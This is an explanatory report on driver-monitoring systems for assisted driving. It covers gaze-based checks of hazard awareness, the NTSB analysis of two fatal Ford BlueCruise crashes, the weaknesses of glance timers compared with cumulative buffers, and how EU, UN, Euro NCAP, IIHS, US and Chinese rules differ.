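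The new model is better but still makes many mistakes. If a car gave a warning whenever the model labelled a road user "unnoticed", about a quarter of the warnings would concern something the driver had already seen, and the car would give no warning about nearly a quarter of the road users the driver had missed. The comparison with the earlier method may also overstate the new model's advantage, because Biswas and colleagues had to rebuild that method without its original code, left out some of its features, and trained it on only part of their data.

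The check would probably work less well in a car than in the simulator, where the headset tracked the eyes from close up and the simulator supplied the exact position of every road user. When the network also had to find the road users in an ordinary colour image, its accuracy fell to 54.3%, about the same as labelling everything "unnoticed". A car could use a separate detector to find them, but the detector would add its own errors. Video of the road may help to correct a poor gaze signal. *MAAD* (2021) describes a model that combines this video with a noisy gaze estimate to correct the estimate and to estimate what the driver is aware of.

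The button presses are also an imperfect record of awareness. A driver who sees a cyclist but is too busy steering to press anything counts as unaware. People who know they must report every road user probably also search for them more actively than they would on a commute. The extra searching distorts the measurement, but it might be useful in a car, because a supervising driver who had to press a button for each new hazard would have to keep looking. But the task might become as automatic as nudging the wheel, and nobody seems to have tested it in assisted driving.

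### How many warnings could a car leave out?

One reason to check what drivers have noticed is that cars now give many warnings when there is little danger. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (Seaman, Gershon and colleagues, 2022) reports on 37 people in the Boston area who each drove a 2016 Range Rover Evoque or a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The cars gave 2,033 forward-collision alerts over roughly 50,000 miles of everyday driving. Analysts watched video of each alert and rated how likely a crash had been.

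| Rating | Range Rover | Volvo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance (no relevant vehicle ahead) | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| Crash unlikely | 1,696 | 139 | 1,835 |
| Crash possible but not imminent | 75 | 76 | 151 |
| Crash possible and imminent | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The first two rows add up to 1,873 alerts, or 92% of the total. Drivers got an alert about every 25 miles, but one that called for immediate action only about every 5,600 miles.

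The 92% figure depends heavily on the Range Rover, which gave 1,790 of the alerts, apparently because a few drivers had chosen its most cautious setting. In the Volvo, the first two categories made up 67% of alerts. A low rating doesn't make an alert useless, since an early warning should arrive before a crash becomes likely. Some of the ratings may also be wrong, because most clips had only one analyst.

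Zhao, Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) found similar results with another group of drivers. In *Driver Behavior in Response to Forward Collision Warnings Considering Driving Context*, they studied 1,429 alerts that 14 Tesla owners received on ordinary roads. They rated 67% of the alerts "crash unlikely" and 22% "nuisance".

These ratings don't measure what a notice check would save, because the analysts judged the danger and not whether the driver had already seen it. More relevantly, when Biswas and Gideon's group went back to the 2,033 alerts, they found that the original analysts had labelled the driver as distracted in only 79 (4%). In the nine most serious cases, the cars were on average already slowing down 1.5 seconds before the alert, so some of those drivers had probably seen the danger too. The Tesla owners also looked at the road more and more in the seconds before an alert.

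A perfect check of whether drivers had noticed a hazard could therefore remove most of these alerts, but a real one would have to be extremely accurate to be worth having. If drivers had missed the hazard in 79 of the 2,033 cases, and a check made errors at the same rates as the new model did in the simulator, I roughly estimate that it would suppress most of the 1,954 unnecessary alerts, but also about 18 of the 79 necessary ones.

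 Softening or briefly delaying an alert, instead of silencing it, would limit the harm from such errors.

### Putting the warning where the driver is looking

A car that tracks gaze can also choose where to show a warning. *Gaze-contingent interfaces* (Addi, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft, tested this with 16 Mercedes-Benz employees in a stationary mock-up of a car. A screen in front of them played a highway video to simulate Level 2 driving. Participants did memory and arithmetic tasks on the central display and had to touch the steering wheel whenever a hands-on-wheel message appeared.

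In one condition, the message always appeared on the instrument display behind the wheel. In the other, it appeared on whichever of the two displays the participant was looking at, which in practice was the central one. Participants took an average of 1.60 seconds to notice the message in the first condition and 0.33 seconds in the second. They did worse on one of the two memory tasks when the message appeared where they were looking, presumably because it interrupted them.

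Much of this reduction follows from how Addi defined noticing. It counted a participant as having noticed the message once their gaze rested on it, and it recorded a time of zero if they were already looking at that spot. Moving the message to where people are looking necessarily shortens that time, whether or not they take the message in. The averages also leave out cases where participants touched the wheel before looking at the message, which happened 30% of the time when the message was always on the instrument display. Addi attributes these cases to peripheral vision, but the message came at regular intervals, so some participants may have anticipated it.

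Nobody was driving, and the experiment tested whether people noticed a message, not a hazard. A driver who reads a warning on the central display still has to look up and find the danger. An earlier simulator study by Pomarjanschi and others, which Addi cites, is closer to what a supervising driver needs. It guided drivers' eyes to hazards with cues that depended on where they were looking. Drivers noticed the hazards 23% sooner and had fewer collisions.

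### What cars on sale can do

No carmaker appears to have announced that a car now on sale checks whether the driver has noticed individual hazards. Whether any car does so is hard to confirm, because carmakers rarely publish the rules that trigger their alerts.

The closest product seems to be a system from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance. *Presenting the Mobileye Driver Monitoring System* (Mobileye, 2025) describes comparing the driver's gaze with what the road cameras detect to assess whether the driver has noticed a pedestrian or cyclist. The car can then soften its response if the driver has noticed them, or give an alert if not. The system could also require a glance at the side mirror before an automated lane change. This check would be more modest but easier, because the mirror stays in the same place and the system can determine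 in advance when the driver should look at it.

In March 2026, Mobileye announced that a large, unnamed American carmaker would put the system into future vehicles, with production due to start in 2027. Mobileye expects the system to reach millions of cars, but has not published figures for how often it registers a pedestrian as noticed when the driver has missed them.

Researchers have not shown that such warnings help drivers, either. In his doctoral thesis, *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving* (2024), Biswas demonstrated alerts about important road users that a driver had missed, but only on replayed simulator drives, so no driver could respond to them.

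## What did driver monitoring miss in the two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes?

Two crashes in early 2024 showed that a driver can pass a simple check of gaze direction without really watching the road. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary vehicle on a US highway at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved. In the five seconds before each impact, the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive.

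### Two crashes, eight days apart

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data stored in the cars or sent to Ford.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Road | Interstate 10, straight and lit | Interstate 95, a curve in a work zone |
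| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Vehicles struck | Honda CR-V | Hyundai Elantra, pushed into a Toyota Prius |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze, last 5 seconds | Mostly on the central screen | On the road throughout |

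The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, was following navigation directions to a charging station. Traffic was sparse, and he had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Officers found no signs that he was intoxicated. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication. Intoxication may be why the Honda had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

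In Philadelphia, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, was travelling 27 mph over the work zone's speed limit. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19, against a state standard of 0.08, and thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment. She was also probably using a phone. At her speed, the curve limited her view of the Elantra to about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them shortly before the crash.

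In both crashes, the system failed without warning the driver. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving, because the company was concerned that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles and brake for no reason. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention this rule. That omission could easily lead drivers to expect the car to brake when it would not, a mismatch like those in the Volvo experiments.

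Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars and did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and highway speed. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

### A timer that a glance could reset

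BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking, and it counts only the windshield as the road. When the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds without a break, the car gives its first alert, normally a message on the instrument display and a chime. If the driver is already looking at that display, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

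Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, except in unusual cases, such as after an alert to a driver who was looking at the floor, when Ford required a longer look. The rule limited how long a driver could look away at one time, but put almost no limit on the total. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96% of the drive looking away and never get an alert.

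The San Antonio driver's last five seconds followed a milder version of this pattern.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Ford's timer at the end (alert at 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 |
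| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

He spent only one of the five seconds looking at the road, but the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. (The first figure assumes that he began looking at the screen when the recording began, but he may have started slightly earlier.) Each of his three looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest single glance at an in-car device that US federal guidelines recommend.

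The monitoring system also separately assessed distraction from the pattern of the driver's gaze over time. Like the timer, this assessment failed to respond to the pattern, and it classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

These durations are approximate because the system recorded the driver's gaze only five times a second. The final look at the road may be based on a single reading. The driver's account broadly supports the gaze data, since he told Ford he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He also said he was definitely paying attention to the road, and he may have believed that because he kept looking up.

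### Why a short look was not enough

The NTSB concluded that glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds were too short for the driver to recognise the Honda as a hazard. On a dark road, a stopped car with its lights on looks much like a moving one. The main clue that it has stopped is its growing size, which a driver has to watch for a while to notice.

People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites a 2019 laboratory study by Wolfe and others in which people could detect an obvious hazard after seeing less than half a second of road video, but half of the scenes contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva and others put hazards in only 1% of scenes in a 2022 study, people who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of the hazards. Stationary cars on an open highway at night are far rarer than the hazards in either study. A timer that resets after a 0.2-second look at the road works as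 if that look restored the driver's full awareness, but these results suggest that it often restores very little.

### Adding the glances together

An alternative is to keep a running total of how much the driver has looked away. *Issues related to the driver distraction detection algorithm AttenD* (Kircher and Ahlström, 2009) describes a method that does this with a two-second "attention buffer". The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills while the driver looks at it. The algorithm classes the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty, which can happen after one long look away or several short ones.

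In *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher explain that when the driver looks back at the road, the buffer waits 0.1 seconds before refilling, because the eyes and mind need time to readjust. A look at a mirror or the speedometer doesn't drain the buffer for the first second, because drivers need to check them. The driver gets a warning only above 50 km/h (31 mph), and not while braking, signalling or steering sharply.

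Suppose the buffer was full five seconds before the San Antonio crash, and that it refills as fast as it drains. (Kircher and colleagues do not state the refill rate in that paper.) The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The driver looks at the screen for 1.4 seconds, and the buffer falls from 2.0 to 0.6 seconds.
2. He looks at the road for 0.4 seconds. After the 0.1-second delay, the buffer gains 0.3 seconds and reaches 0.9.
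3. He looks at the screen again, this time for 1.6 seconds. The buffer runs out after 0.9 seconds, which is 2.3 seconds before impact.

At 74.7 mph a car covers 33.4 metres a second, so the Ford would have been about 77 metres (252 feet) from the Honda when the buffer ran out. Ford's timer was then at 0.9 seconds, more than four seconds short of an alert.

The result does not depend much on the assumed refill rate, because the buffer would have lasted through the second look at the screen only if it refilled more than three times as fast as it drained. Assuming that the buffer started full also favors the driver. He received an alert eight seconds before impact, after looking away for at least five seconds, so the buffer would have been empty then. To refill it before the recording began, he would have had to look at the road without a break for 2.1 of the next three seconds. Otherwise, the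 buffer would have run out sooner.

This example illustrates how the two rules differ, but it doesn't show that the crash was avoidable. A car needs about 57 metres to stop from 74.7 mph if it brakes at 1 g, the rate the NTSB assumes in its examples. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake fully within about 0.6 seconds of the warning. Few people could do that after looking up from a screen. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving, which the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short look inside the car and 2 seconds after a longer one. A driver who braked after 1.5 seconds would still have hit the Honda at about 54 mph. Swerving might have worked better, but there isn't enough data to tell.

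### The alerts that came earlier

The driver's longer looks away, before the last five seconds, are stronger evidence for a cumulative rule. The alert eight seconds before impact came after the driver had looked away for either five or eight seconds (Ford's records do not distinguish between the two). A two-second buffer would have run out at least three seconds before that alert, when the Ford was still at least 11 seconds from the Honda, or at least 370 metres at a steady speed. The Honda came into clear view at about 400 metres, so a warning then could have given the driver time to see it and stop.

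But Ford's own alert also left enough time to stop. Eight seconds before impact, the car was still about 270 metres away, several times its stopping distance. The alert did not escalate, so the driver presumably looked up, but within three seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. An earlier alert would not have helped much if he had responded the same way. The Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel and then let go behaved similarly, but they had a month to develop the habit, and this driver's habits are unknown.

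The NTSB adds the two long looks to the last five seconds and estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. The first long look must have started 34 to 37 seconds before the crash, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds. The estimate may also be too low, because it includes only the looks found in the surviving data. The car stored detailed gaze data for just five seconds, and a second module that should have saved images of the road and other data on the automation recorded nothing about the crash.

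In Philadelphia, the driver received one alert, 26 seconds before impact, and the system recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds later. She was then travelling at about 71 mph, more than 700 metres from the Elantra, and could not yet see it. The alert returned her eyes to the road, which is all such an alert can do, but it did not affect what she did next.

### What a stricter rule would cost drivers

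A cumulative rule helps only if drivers respond to it and can tolerate it. Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD on public roads in Sweden with seven people, who drove a 2007 Saab manually. For about ten days the system gave no warnings and only recorded when it would have given them. For the next three weeks it warned drivers by vibrating the seat.

The warnings made no visible difference to how quickly drivers looked back at the road. The researchers suggest that a vibrating seat may have been a poor prompt to look up, and that the warnings may have affected behaviour they did not analyse. They ran no statistical tests because the trial had only seven drivers, so it is weak evidence that such warnings fail and no evidence that they work.

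On average, each driver covered 4,350 km and triggered 564 warnings, including silent ones, or about one every 7.7 km (4.8 miles). The Tesla drivers in Mueller's study received reminders more often, so this rate may be tolerable. But it varied very widely between drivers, and people who look away more during assisted driving would trigger more warnings than these manual drivers did.

Some of the warnings would also be unnecessary, because the original buffer drains at the same rate on an empty road as in heavy traffic. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes a later version, AttenD2.0, which uses several buffers to take account of the driving situation. That might reduce needless warnings, but it might also have let the driver in the San Antonio crash look away for longer, because the road was straight and nearly empty.

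### When the eyes point the right way

AttenD would have made no difference in the last seconds of the Philadelphia crash. Ford's monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze as on the road for all of the five seconds before impact, so AttenD's buffer would have been full. A single camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forwards, eyes open, holding a dark object that was probably a phone. The NTSB found that the system could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at an object in the same line of sight.

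The two crashes therefore involved different errors. In San Antonio, the camera appears to have measured the driver's gaze fairly well, but the software applied a poor rule to the measurements. In Philadelphia, the measurement was misleading, and no rule about the length or number of glances could have corrected it. The system would have had to detect the phone or some other sign that the driver was not paying attention to the road. Matching her gaze to individual vehicles might not have been enough, because a phone between her and the Elantra would be in almost the same direction as the Elantra.

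An unusually fixed gaze is one possible sign, since it was associated with crashing in the Volvo experiments. But attentive drivers also look straight ahead for five seconds at a time, and the data from this crash cover too short a period to show whether her gaze was unusual.

The monitoring system also could not detect that she was drunk, because Ford designed it to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. The car had a separate drowsiness feature, but it works by measuring how unsteadily a person steers, so it cannot assess the driver while BlueCruise is steering.

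It is unclear how much the Philadelphia driver would have benefited from better monitoring. Alcohol, the phone and the speed could each have delayed her response, and the NTSB says they may have made one another worse. It also names overreliance on the automation as a cause of both crashes. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was apparently sober, had bought the car new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The investigators could not interview the Philadelphia driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from her apparent phone use and the earlier alert. She might have crashed without BlueCruise too, since people also drink and use phones in cars with no automation.

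### Ford's response

In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Noble quotes Ford spokesperson Amy Mast as saying the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Mast called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes and said Ford would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

The first point is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the glance timer worked as Ford had designed it and the investigators objected to the design. They concluded that a timer that brief glances can reset does not effectively reduce visual distraction. The point about alcohol fits Philadelphia much better than San Antonio, where the only driver known to have been drinking was in the stationary Honda. His drinking may explain why the Honda was in the lane, but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it.

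Ford also told Noble that drivers must have automatic emergency braking switched on to use BlueCruise version 1.4 or later. Both crashed cars ran version 1.0, which allowed drivers to switch emergency braking off. Neither driver had done so, but the brakes still did not activate, so the newer requirement would not have changed either crash.

The NTSB considered BlueCruise's combination of gaze tracking and steering sensors an improvement on systems that use steering force alone, and both IIHS and *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. The NTSB has asked Ford to make the system warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and tell whether they are looking at the road or a phone. The request covers only new vehicles.

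## What must carmakers do to keep drivers engaged?

The NTSB can recommend that Ford change BlueCruise, but it cannot order the change. In the EU, authorities must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains that in the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. Europe therefore has binding rules on driver monitoring, while carmakers in the US mostly face consumer ratings, recommendations and the threat of a recall.

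The EU figures below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), and the UN figures from the original text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Euro NCAP figures come from the NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes. The IIHS figures are the requirements for its top grade for attention reminders.

| Instrument | Force | What the car must detect | Latest first warning | What happens next |
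|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Law for all new cars | Eyes turned down, away from the road | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds from 20 km/h | Nothing beyond the warning |
| UN Regulation 171, original text | Condition for approving Level 2 systems | Hands off the wheel, eyes off the road | 5 seconds, or 10 for hands if the driver is watching the road | Stronger signals, then a controlled stop |
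| Euro NCAP | Needed for a top rating | Eyes off the road, phone use | 3 seconds in one look, or 10 seconds in total within 30 | The driver must look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the count |
| IIHS | Needed for a top grade | Hands, head or eyes, and a phone-like object | 15 seconds, with two kinds of alert | A third kind of alert, or slowing, within 20 seconds |
| US federal law | None | Nothing | None | Nothing |

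### The EU's distraction warning

The EU has required distraction warnings in new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The requirement is meant for driving in general, not just assisted driving.

The timer runs only while the driver looks into a zone that begins 30° below eye level, where a phone in the lap would be. By default, this zone excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10° margin around them, as well as anything more than 55° to either side. A driver could therefore look out of a side window indefinitely without getting a warning. The Philadelphia driver, who was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, might not have got one either, because she would have seen the phone against the windscreen.

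The rule also covers only unbroken looks. The timer must ignore the briefest flicks of the eyes, but carmakers don't have to make it add up a series of short looks. None of the San Antonio driver's looks at his screen in the last five seconds was long enough to trigger a warning.

A car may switch off its distraction warning during assisted driving if the assistance has its own "appropriate" driver monitoring system. This can give the driver more time to look away. If someone driving manually at motorway speed looks down at a phone, the car must warn them within 3.5 seconds, but Regulation 171 lets it wait five seconds when the assistance is on. However, Regulation 171 covers more kinds of look, including looks at the instrument panel.

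Countries outside the EU may adopt the same approach. In 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted 35 to 0 for a new regulation on distraction warnings, based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. It adopted a companion regulation on drowsiness by the same vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*.

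### UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 sets the conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", its name for a broad class of Level 2 systems. The original text requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes. If a driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car must escalate at least this fast:

1. By 5 seconds, it shows a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration.
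2. By 8 seconds, it strengthens the request, always with a sound or vibration.
3. By 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take control immediately.
4. By 18 seconds, it begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

At 130 km/h (81 mph), a car travels 180 metres in the first five seconds and 650 metres in the full 18 seconds. If prolonged disengagement triggers a second such stop, the carmaker must also lock the driver out of the assistance system for the rest of the drive.

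A driver counts as re-engaged after looking back at the road for a "sufficient" time, which can be as short as 0.2 seconds, the figure BlueCruise used. But the EUR-Lex text also requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look at the road or giving the next alert immediately. It does not specify how many short looks are too many, so the protection depends on what the carmaker chooses and how strictly the approval authority examines it.

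The regulation also requires a limited form of system commentary. The car's messages must encourage drivers to understand what the system can do, what it is about to do and what remains their job. The car must also tell the driver when it detects that it is approaching one of the system's limits, but this would not cover a silent failure, which the car does not detect.

Carmakers must not describe a system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. In an experiment by Russell and colleagues, drivers who had heard an exaggerated description were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, which gives some support for this rule.

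### Hands-free driving under the UN rules

The original regulation required a hands-on request after at most ten seconds. Later amendments have relaxed this. The first set allowed cars to skip hands-on requests and start some manoeuvres themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). The UN forum adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

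Under the second set, a car can overtake without asking the driver to confirm, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The driver may keep both hands off the wheel on motorways but must hold it on other roads. Draft wording summarised by GlobalAutoRegs extends hands-free use to "highway-like" roads. These have a barrier between directions and no junctions or crossings at road level, but don't ban pedestrians and cyclists. The draft also adds a test with a bicycle travelling along the road.

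The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects that a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else, and that current eye tracking cannot detect this. The Volvo experiments support that objection, but neither they nor VDA's research suggests that a hands-on rule would solve the problem.

Some governments had doubts too. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that the amendments might bring assisted driving too close to full automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one, but this does not show whether the earlier versions worked.

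### Tesla's approval in Europe

A dispute over Tesla may show how much these limits restrict carmakers. On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to resume steering immediately. According to RDW, sensors check that drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are available to steer, and the car temporarily locks out drivers who are persistently inattentive.

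The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) describes the Dutch approval as one under Regulation 171. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reports that RDW relied on Article 39, an exception for technology that EU rules do not yet cover. Both can be correct if the regulation covers only part of what the system does. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) says the system appeared to go beyond even the second set of amendments.

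RDW based its decision on more than 18 months of testing, including over 1,000 test runs of its own. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, adds that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) without "any relevant incidents". RDW does not define "relevant", and the distance is too short to show much about safety, since even in the United States there is only about one road death per 80 million miles. In April, RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance, but its June statement called it "at least as safe".

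Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). However, RDW requires Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

In November, Tesla made a further change, reducing the most that the system may exceed speed limits in Europe from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a 100 km/h road, that lowers the maximum from 150 to 110 km/h, which gives a driver who looks up late more time to act.

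Tesla's system, now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", needs a majority on a committee of member states to be approved throughout the EU. The committee's meeting has been postponed to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026), when a vote is possible (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). France will vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

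### Euro NCAP and IIHS ratings

No law requires carmakers to meet Euro NCAP's limits, but a car needs a driver monitoring system with eye tracking to earn a top rating. Euro NCAP is the only one of these bodies known to set a numerical limit on repeated short looks away from the road. The car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and a quick glance at the road does not reset the count.

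Even this limit is fairly loose. If a two-second look at the road clears both counts, a driver could repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and back for two, spending 59% of the drive looking elsewhere without an alert. The equivalent figure was 96% under BlueCruise's timer.

Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone in several positions, including on the left and right sides of the steering wheel. The positions the NTSB lists are below the driver's view through the windscreen. A phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road, as the one in Philadelphia probably was, might still escape detection.

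IIHS tests how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the hands-on check. Its safeguard ratings cover more than monitoring. For example, a system loses credit if it works with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

IIHS published its first ratings, covering 14 systems, in March 2024. It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two others marginal and 11 poor. None earned the top rating of good. BlueCruise was rated poor, although the NTSB describes IIHS's assessment of it as favourable compared with other systems. The ratings apply to the software of the time, and carmakers have released many updates since.

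*Consumer Reports* and IIHS both rate Level 2 systems, but the NTSB found that they sometimes reached different conclusions about the same vehicle. Buyers therefore can't treat either rating as a definitive measure of how well a car keeps its driver engaged.

### No federal standard in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, but it has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to do the work alone. At a public meeting in November 2025, NHTSA presented the first results of research meant to produce objective, repeatable tests of how well monitoring prevents distraction. By March 2026, when the NTSB issued its BlueCruise report, NHTSA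 had not turned this research into a rule.

Without a standard, NHTSA has to act after cars are on the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot's safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

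Only four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited its own preliminary test results and crashes in cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A software recall can change millions of cars within weeks, but without a required level of performance, the regulator and the carmaker can disagree about whether the problem has been fixed.

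That disagreement has continued. Popa reports that in September 2026 a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos are evidence that the monitoring can fail, but they can't show how often, because nobody filmed the drivers it kept awake.

Since 2021, carmakers in the United States have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, and ETSC would like Europe to copy this system. But the database has large gaps. Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35. The NTSB attributes much of this difference to Tesla's cars sending crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB.

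### The NTSB's recommendations of 2026

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The monitoring would have to at least detect repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, as the board asked of Ford. Its alerts would also have to engage more than one of the driver's senses and come early enough to keep glances away short.

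The letter leaves the specific numbers to NHTSA. It also asks the agency to require new Level 2 cars to record driver alerts and monitoring-system faults, so that investigators can find out what happened before a crash.

The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines covering maximum speeds for assisted driving and the use of safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, whenever the assistance is on. The guidelines would also promote "driver engagement by design", which means designing the assistance to keep drivers involved instead of relying on a monitor to catch those who have stopped paying attention.

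The NTSB considers designing cars to keep drivers engaged a stronger approach than warnings, because telling drivers to pay attention has had limited effect. Its main example is shared steering. A car with shared steering holds its lane less precisely, which discourages overreliance, as Pipkorn and colleagues also argued. The NTSB bases its view partly on a survey in which the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the manufacturer. Differences between the buyers of each brand could explain some of that range.

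The NTSB acknowledges that only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit of shared steering. The UN amendments therefore conflict with the NTSB's preferred approach. A driver with both hands off the wheel can't share the steering, so a hands-free car depends more on its camera.

### China's draft standard

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a binding safety standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. The draft would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, and the ministry planned to bring it into force from 2027. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country was still developing its standard and watching Regulation 171 closely, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's request for evidence about the earlier UN rules suggests it may not automatically copy the later amendments.

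### Hands, eyes or understanding?

| Instrument | Hands | Eyes | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | No | Yes | No, but carmakers may add a check for cognitive distraction |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, with exceptions for hands-free use | Yes | Messages must encourage it, but the car need not test it |
| Euro NCAP limits | No | Yes, and phone use | No |
| IIHS | Yes | Yes, and phone use | No |
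| NTSB's request to NHTSA | Not specified | Yes, and phone use | No |

None of these instruments requires the car to ask the driver questions about the road, hold a conversation or prompt a spoken commentary. They also don't require it to check that the driver has noticed a particular pedestrian or stopped car.

Regulation 171 comes closest to requiring cars to question drivers. When a car proposes a manoeuvre that needs confirmation, such as a lane change, it must wait for the driver to agree. But a driver can agree without checking the next lane, so agreement doesn't show that they have seen what is in it. The car must also tell the driver when it needs them to check a mirror, but the regulation does not explicitly require it to verify that they looked. Mobileye's proposed check for a glance at the side mirror would do that.

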